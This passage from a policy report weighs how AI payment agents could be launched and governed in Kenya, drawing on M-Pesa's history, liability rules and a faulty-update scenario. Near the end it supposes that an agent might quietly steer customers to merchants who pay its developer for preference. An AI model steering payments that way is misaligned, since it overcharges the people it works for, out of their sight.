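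Safaricom's terms provide some basis for reversing the payments in bulk. They require people who receive money by mistake to return it, and allow Safaricom to reverse the payment if they don't. It is unknown whether Safaricom would do this for thousands of payments at once without asking each recipient.

Companies that held the money themselves have quickly promised to fix faults that affected many customers at once. In January 2016 the South African phone company Vodacom debited some customers twice on a Friday, texted them that afternoon and promised refunds by Monday, according to TechCentral's *Vodacom double debits customers* (2016). After an outage at M-Shwari, a savings and loan service on M-Pesa, Safaricom said it was reconciling accounts and that no funds would be lost, according to TechCabal's *NCBA works to restore M-Shwari after outage locked customers out of savings*. Neither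 report shows how many customers got their money on time.

A bulk correction can miss some of the affected customers. GitHub's *Revenge of the double billing* (2009) describes how the software company charged customers twice and then cancelled the duplicate charges in one batch. GitHub thought it had fixed the problem until a user reported a double charge. The batch had missed a few people whose cards had been declined earlier, so an employee refunded them by hand. A payment company should therefore keep taking complaints even after it believes it has refunded everyone.

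The developer could stop the fault in minutes by restoring the previous version. Safaricom could stop it as quickly by cancelling the developer's access to M-Pesa's interfaces, and customers could still pay by hand. Overcharging by cash agents can't be stopped centrally in this way, because suspending all the agents would stop most people from withdrawing cash.

The switch is worth using even on fairly weak evidence. In the example, a one-hour pause would delay about 13,900 payments and prevent about 139 from being misdirected. Most bills can wait an hour, so stopping one real fault early would justify several false alarms. Someone with the authority to use the switch has to be on duty, including at night and at weekends.

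Safaricom can block an AI agent only if it can identify the agent's payments. It could probably identify them if the developer has its own credentials. It might not be able to if the agent operates the customer's ordinary app, or if each business runs its own copy of the software with its own credentials, as with Gabriel Mahia's connector. When businesses run their own copies, the developer may also be unable to force them to install a fix.

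Releasing updates gradually would limit the damage before anyone used the switch. If the developer gave the new model to 1% of users for the first two days, the fault would misdirect about KSh 67,000 instead of KSh 6.7 million. The developer would have to check those users' payments, since 67 misdirected ones are unlikely to attract much attention on their own.

### Who would pay for the faulty update

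In Kenya, users might have to bear any losses the companies couldn't recover. Safaricom's terms make customers responsible for all instructions to their accounts and exclude claims unless the company's wilful default caused the loss. Read literally, these terms would protect Safaricom even if its own AI agent misread the receipt, though a court might refuse to enforce them. If an outside developer supplied the agent, users could try to claim against that developer, but Ashfords warns that every contract in the chain may place liability on somebody else.

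British law is less clear here than for the stolen phone number. The regulation on *Non-execution or defective or late execution of payment transactions* makes a bank liable to its customer for carrying out a payment correctly. But another part of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* treats a payment as correct if it went to the account number the bank was given. If the customer supplied the wrong number, the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

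The result would therefore depend on whose software made the mistake. If the bank's own agent misread the receipt, the customer could argue that she supplied the right number and the bank changed it. If she chose an outside agent, the bank could argue that the wrong number came from her side. For payments through a licensed payment initiation service, her bank must refund a defective payment first, but it could argue that a payment to the number it received wasn't defective. The refund scheme for authorised payment fraud wouldn't help, because there was no fraudster.

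The law firm Pinsent Masons also considers it unclear whether the user, the AI developer, the payment company or the merchant would be liable for an agent's error. In July 2026 the British Treasury asked how the rules on consent, authentication and liability should change for payments made by AI agents, according to Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services*. British customers have much better protection against thieves than Kenyans do, but their advantage is less certain when an AI agent makes a mistake.

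### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a lost KSh 1,000 the same for everyone, but a household with no savings could miss a meal or have its electricity cut off, and it still owes the bill the agent was supposed to pay. The formula also treats money returned after three weeks as if it had never been lost, which leaves out the interest a family pays if it borrows at a high rate in the meantime.

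Lost trust is missing too. Tech-ish reports that after the overdraft deductions, which were mostly small, customers questioned whether their money was safe in M-Pesa at all. Someone who goes back to carrying cash is more exposed to theft and loses a service she found useful. These harms could outweigh the money that went astray, particularly if people who never used an AI agent also lose confidence.

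Finally, a constant daily loss is a reasonable assumption for a software fault but not for a fraud that criminals can copy. If a fraud began at KSh 3.3 million a day and grew steadily, doubling every week, customers would lose about KSh 530 million over 30 days after recovering 10%, nearly six times the formula's KSh 90 million. If the fraud were stopped in two days and customers recovered 80%, they would lose KSh 1.4 million, almost the same as with constant daily losses.

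## Launch early, restrict first or limit what agents can do

The main proposals for AI agents in these countries are to launch them early and fix problems as they appear, to hold them back until institutions can manage them, to allow them only narrow permissions, or to build local bodies that can test systems and reject them. Few people hold only one of these views. The lawyer Stella Muraguri, for example, wants narrow permissions but also expects Kenya to require testing before launch. Still, the proposals lead to different decisions when a product is ready before the law and the regulator are.

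### How M-Pesa started without a payments law

M-Pesa is the obvious precedent for launching early. Kenya's central bank checked a good deal before letting it start in March 2007, but parliament didn't pass the National Payment System Act until 2011, and the detailed regulations followed in 2014.

The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study written in close collaboration with the central bank, describes a review of M-Pesa that lasted about six months. Safaricom approached the bank in August 2006. The bank's staff worried about money laundering, failure of the new technology, and whether M-Pesa was a banking business, which only a licensed bank could run.

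In January 2007 the central bank's lawyers concluded that M-Pesa wasn't a banking business. Customers' money would sit in a trust account at a commercial bank, where Safaricom couldn't lend it or spend it on its own business, and customers would earn no interest. That left the central bank with no clear power over M-Pesa. The central bank was willing to wait for a payments law, but Safaricom wanted more certainty before launching. In February the central bank sent a short "letter of no objection". Safaricom had to protect customers against fraud and loss, guard against money laundering, keep records for regulators and obey existing laws. Customers could send at most KSh 35,000 at a time and KSh 50,000 a day.

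The technical review was not fully independent, because Consult Hyperion, the consultancy that did it, had also developed M-Pesa's software. The product also kept changing after the letter. M-Pesa had started as a pilot for repaying small loans, according to GSMA's *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (2015), and by March 2008 employers were using it to pay salaries. By December 2008, M-Pesa had over 4.5 million customers, and parliament still hadn't begun work on the payments bill. That month the finance minister publicly asked for an audit, saying, "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well."

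M-Pesa turned out well, but Kenya's digital lenders also launched before the law was ready, and the results were much worse. CGAP's *Innovation for Inclusion* reports that a phone survey backed by the central bank found a late repayment rate of 47% and a default rate of 12% among digital borrowers. Many of the lending apps came from abroad, and nobody had required them to accept conditions before they started. M-Pesa's history therefore supports letting a large local company start under conditions, with low limits and regular reports, but it gives much weaker support for letting anyone connect an AI agent to the payment system.

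A regulator would also learn less from reviewing an AI agent before launch than it did from reviewing M-Pesa. M-Pesa's software handled the same instruction the same way each time, so test results from December still applied in March. The developer of an AI agent may replace the model in that time.

### Did M-Pesa lift 2% of households out of poverty?

The best-known estimate of what Kenya gained from M-Pesa comes from *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016). Suri and Jack concluded that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the country's total, out of extreme poverty, then defined as living on less than $1.25 per person per day.

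They couldn't simply compare users with non-users, because users were richer and better educated to begin with. Instead, they counted the cash agents within a kilometre of each household. Between 2008 and 2010 this number grew much faster near some households than near others, and they argue that the growth had little to do with how well off people were or would become. They then estimated

outcome in 2014 = *a* + *b* × growth in nearby cash agents + household characteristics + location + error

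where *b* is the effect of one extra cash agent nearby. The location term means that they compared households within the same area, typically one of about 3,000 households.

| Effect of one extra cash agent within 1 km | All households | Households headed by women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumption per person in 2014 | 1.2% higher | 3.1% higher |
| Change in consumption per person, 2008–14 | No significant effect | 1.4% higher |
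| Share in extreme poverty in 2014 | 0.7 points lower | 1.5 points lower |

To get the national total, Suri and Jack applied these effects to the average growth in cash agents and scaled the result up to the number of households concerned. The article calls the total "at least" 194,000 in one place and "as many as" 194,000 in another. It is really a central estimate. If it scales with the overall poverty effect, the sampling error alone allows anything from about 85,000 to 300,000. (The article also says that Kenya has 5 million households, which would make 194,000 nearly 4%. The 2009 census counted almost nine million, so 2% is closer.)

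The middle row of the table weakens the headline finding. When Suri and Jack measured the change since 2008, which removes differences between households that already existed then, only households headed by women showed a clear gain. But M-Pesa had been running for over a year by the 2008 survey, so the starting figures may already include some of its effect.

Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, reject the finding almost completely, but some of their objections are weak. They say the study has no control group, but the 55% of households that had no growth in nearby cash agents served as a comparison. They also point out that many new businesses fail. In one survey, almost 46% of small Kenyan firms closed within a year. But Suri and Jack measured consumption in 2014, so their averages already include families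 whose businesses had failed by then.

Bateman and colleagues also suspect that cash agents opened where people were already richer. Suri and Jack checked this and found no link between the growth in cash agents and earlier consumption. Paul Gubbins (2017), in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, found one exception in Suri and Jack's supplementary tables. The number of cash agents grew faster where more people had bank accounts in 2008.

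The objection about displacement is much stronger. If a woman opens a vegetable stall with money her brother sent through M-Pesa, she may take customers from a neighbour who has fewer cash agents nearby. Her gain and the neighbour's loss both widen the gap between them, and the method would attribute the whole gap to M-Pesa. Bateman and colleagues are also right that debt is missing. A family that borrows to buy food looks less poor in a consumption survey, at least until it has to repay.

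Gubbins considers the study strong and careful but thinks its last sentence, which says mobile money causes economic development, goes too far. The survey left out the far north and places without a cash agent, dropped Nairobi after 2011, and lost 35% of the remaining households by 2014. City dwellers made up 64.5% of the original sample, more than double their share of the population. He also suggests that M-Pesa may have helped male-headed households send money to female-headed ones, which tend to have fewer earners per child. That would still benefit the women, but it would be redistribution rather than growth.

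There is better evidence that M-Pesa helped people get through bad periods. Jack and Suri (2014), in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, found that unexpected setbacks reduced consumption by 7% among non-users and had no effect on users, who received more money from a wider range of people. *Mobile money, risk sharing and transaction costs* (2019), a replication, confirmed the main result but couldn't confirm that rural people benefited more. So waiting for the 2011 act would probably have hurt a lot of people, even if the 2% is only a rough guess.

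### What AI agents would add

M-Pesa gave its early customers a cheap alternative to sending money by bus or with a friend. An AI agent would mostly save people effort on payments they can already make, so launching early would bring less benefit than it did with M-Pesa.

Safaricom's Peter Gichangi would disagree. He argues that agents will remove the work of searching for the best deal, and that the larger opportunity is in business. Kenya has over seven million registered businesses. At the April event that Khusoko covered, he imagined an owner whose agent sells to other agents overnight and makes KSh 10,000 in sales the owner would have missed. He added that Safaricom hasn't reached that point yet.

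Bateman's displacement objection applies here too, since a customer who buys at midnight from a shop with an agent might otherwise have bought from another shop in the morning. But an agent that only sells is fairly safe to launch early. It receives money instead of sending it, so the worst it can normally do is sell too cheaply or promise goods the shop doesn't have.

AI agents would come closest to matching M-Pesa's benefit by helping people who can't use the existing mobile money menus. CGAP suggests AI could help people with limited literacy by talking to them in their own dialect. Some of these customers now hand their phone and PIN to a cash agent, so an imperfect AI agent might well be an improvement. There is no estimate of how many people this would help.

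### Restrict first

Rakiya Yusuf of Nigeria's central bank told a conference that no institution should give AI more access, authority or autonomy than it can safely manage. Blaise Ijebor, the bank's director of risk management, warned there that criminals can use AI to imitate voices, invent identities and automate attacks, EconoTimes reports. If attackers are getting stronger anyway, it seems unwise to deploy agents they could exploit to move customers' money.

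Yusuf's principle is hard to disagree with, but it leaves open how much autonomy is too much and who decides. If banks decide for themselves, each can declare itself competent, but if the central bank decides, large banks with big security teams will probably get permission first. Restricting who may enter a market can also do harm. Nigeria licensed banks and some other companies to run mobile money services but barred phone companies from leading them, which seems to have slowed early growth.

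Consumer groups start from what happens to victims. Consumers International argues that bringing people into digital finance without protecting them can't make them more secure. In its 2023 survey of consumer organisations in lower-middle-income countries, 90% reported that consumers lack fair and effective redress, and 75% named fraud and scams as a top threat. These organisations mostly hear from people whose complaints failed, so the 90% figure overstates how bad things are for a typical user. In the 2025 survey, most Kenyans who complained were satisfied, but most of the fraud victims among them, who matter most here, were not.

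The usual reply is that delay also hurts people. CGAP says that 1.3 billion adults still have no account and that regulators should shape innovation rather than slow it. If Kenya's central bank had waited for the 2011 act before allowing M-Pesa, Kenyans would have gone without the service for about four more years.

This reply is weaker for AI agents. An agent can't make payments for someone who has no account, and CGAP itself notes that richer and better-connected people tend to adopt sophisticated services first. It also warns that agents can misdirect customers' funds or leave people stuck with automated refusals that no human reviews.

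A broad restriction on AI would also delay tools that protect people. CGAP's *AI and Responsible Finance* lists software that detects SIM swaps and warns users about scams. Restricting only the authority to send payments would avoid most of the harm from that delay. Banks could still use AI to flag suspicious payments, and an agent could still help customers who need help with the menus by preparing a payment and leaving them to enter the PIN.

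### Limit what agents can do

Visa and the payments company Cellulant argue that agents can launch now if their permissions are narrow and provable. Henry Thuku of Visa wants each agent to hold a token issued to one user for a defined use. Cellulant's technology chief described an agent that buys shares when they reach a set price. Policies enforced outside the agent would stop it from emptying the customer's account, and cryptographic proof would show that it was acting for that customer.

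Muraguri argues that protecting consumers is compatible with innovation. She wants consent to be informed and specific, for data as well as money. An agent that books a hotel receives the customer's travel dates and payment details, and Kenya's data protection law limits what the agent's owner can do with them afterwards. She also warned developers that scaling up automation scales up fraud and bad design too.

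Proof and specific consent work much better together. Suppose a customer tells her agent to "pay my electricity bill" and it pays KSh 9,000 instead of KSh 900. Cryptographic proof that she gave this instruction mainly helps the company, which can use it to refuse a refund. If she had agreed to pay at most KSh 1,500 to one account, proof of that agreement would show that she had not authorized the payment.

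Narrow permissions also make agents less useful. Gichangi's agent chooses between taxi companies, so it can't work from a short list of payees. A customer could instead allow small payments to anyone, up to a daily limit. But even with a limit of KSh 500 a day, a criminal could take KSh 15,000 in a month, so the customer would need a monthly cap too.

It is less clear who would enforce the limits. Visa can enforce them on card tokens and Safaricom on M-Pesa, but a limit inside a developer's own software is only as reliable as the developer. All of these companies earn more when agents make more payments, which gives them a reason to set loose default limits. Visa and Cellulant also sell the technology they recommend.

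A regulator that doesn't understand language models could still require the payment company to enforce a cap, then try to exceed it with test payments. Kenya may not need a new law for this. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that Kenyan regulators have historically issued letters of no objection. The central bank could attach caps to such a letter.

### Build local authority to test and refuse

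Kenya's AI bill would go further. Muraguri told developers in April that the bill treats finance as a high-risk use and that, once it passes, an AI officer will have to test and approve such systems before launch.

The officer would need the means to test them. Adan and colleagues argue that access to a model isn't enough if somebody else controls the terms. A developer might offer free credits for testing and later withdraw them, leaving the evaluator unable to repeat the test on the next version. An evaluator who fears this may also hesitate to publish a bad result. Adan and colleagues want evaluators to have lasting resources and to control their own priorities, methods and publications.

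This is convincing, particularly for products that change every few months. But a regulator needs legal power as well as the ability to test. Without that power, a tester can only publish a warning and hope that somebody acts on it. In 2007 Kenya's central bank had neither an independent test nor clear legal power, but it still got Safaricom to accept conditions because the company wanted the bank's letter. A foreign developer who only needs a connection to M-Pesa has no such reason to cooperate, unless the connection depends on approval.

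Regulators can hire quickly when their leaders want to. CGAP reports that the Bank of Ghana expanded its innovation team from five people to 46 in 2025 and arranged secondments with Singapore's central bank. The headcount doesn't show how many of the 46 could test an AI agent.

Approval could also become a bottleneck. If it takes three months and the developer changes the model every month, the officer will always be approving an outdated version. It would probably work better to approve the agent's permissions once, retest its behaviour at intervals, and keep the power to suspend it. Hundreds of digital lenders in Kenya waited years for licences, but they could keep operating in the meantime. Slow approval would hold back useful products more if agents had to wait for it before operating.

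### Whether mobile money is a good guide

Mobile money is a fairly good guide to what happens after a payment goes wrong. A Kenyan whose AI agent pays the wrong Till will rely on the same customer care line, police and courts as someone who mistyped the number. Unless companies build a separate process, she is probably no more likely to get her money back. The same central banks will also write the rules for AI agents, and their rules for mobile money and digital credit came years late.

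Mobile money is a much worse guide to how often AI agents' payments will go wrong. Cash agents in Ghana overcharged on more than a fifth of test transactions because they profited from it. An AI agent earns no commission, but its developer might. In one of Gichangi's examples, the app picks the taxi company Bolt because Bolt has a special deal that day. If merchants could pay for this kind of preference, customers might pay more without anything unusual appearing on the ledger. Safaricom hasn't announced such a scheme, but it would build the cash agents' conflict of interest into the software.

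Developers can correct an AI agent centrally, whereas Annan's fieldworkers had to go from village to village. But the agents share software, so they can all fail on the same day.

Other differences make M-Pesa's history look too reassuring. Safaricom was a Kenyan company with shops, a licence it could lose and the state as a shareholder, so officials knew whom to contact. The developer of an AI agent may have no office in the country, as was the case with many early lending apps. Criminals can also practise attacks on an AI agent in private, whereas a SIM-swap thief risks arrest at every shop he tries. The low rate of fraudulent SIM swaps is therefore very weak evidence that successful attacks on agents will be rare.

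### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

These camps disagree mostly about facts: how often a tightly limited agent would pay the wrong person, whether companies would keep the limits tight without pressure, how much customers would gain from an earlier launch, and whether a local regulator could run a useful test. Someone who changed their mind on these points would often change their preferred policy too.

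But people who agreed on every fact, including the exact failure rate, could still disagree about whether to launch. Suppose an agent saves each of a million users KSh 50 worth of effort a month, and 500 of them lose KSh 5,000 each. The gains come to KSh 50 million and the losses to KSh 2.5 million. Someone who only compares the totals would launch it, but someone else could reasonably object to 500 families losing a large part of their monthly income so that the others can save a little effort.

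Refunds would settle much of this disagreement. Repaying all 500 would cost KSh 2.50 per user per month, plus something for false claims and administration. If customers wouldn't pay that much for the service, it probably isn't worth KSh 50 to them. If the company refuses to pay, it wants to keep the revenue while a few unlucky customers bear the losses, which is much harder to defend than launching early. People would still disagree about harms that a refund three weeks later can't repair, such as being unable to pay a hospital.
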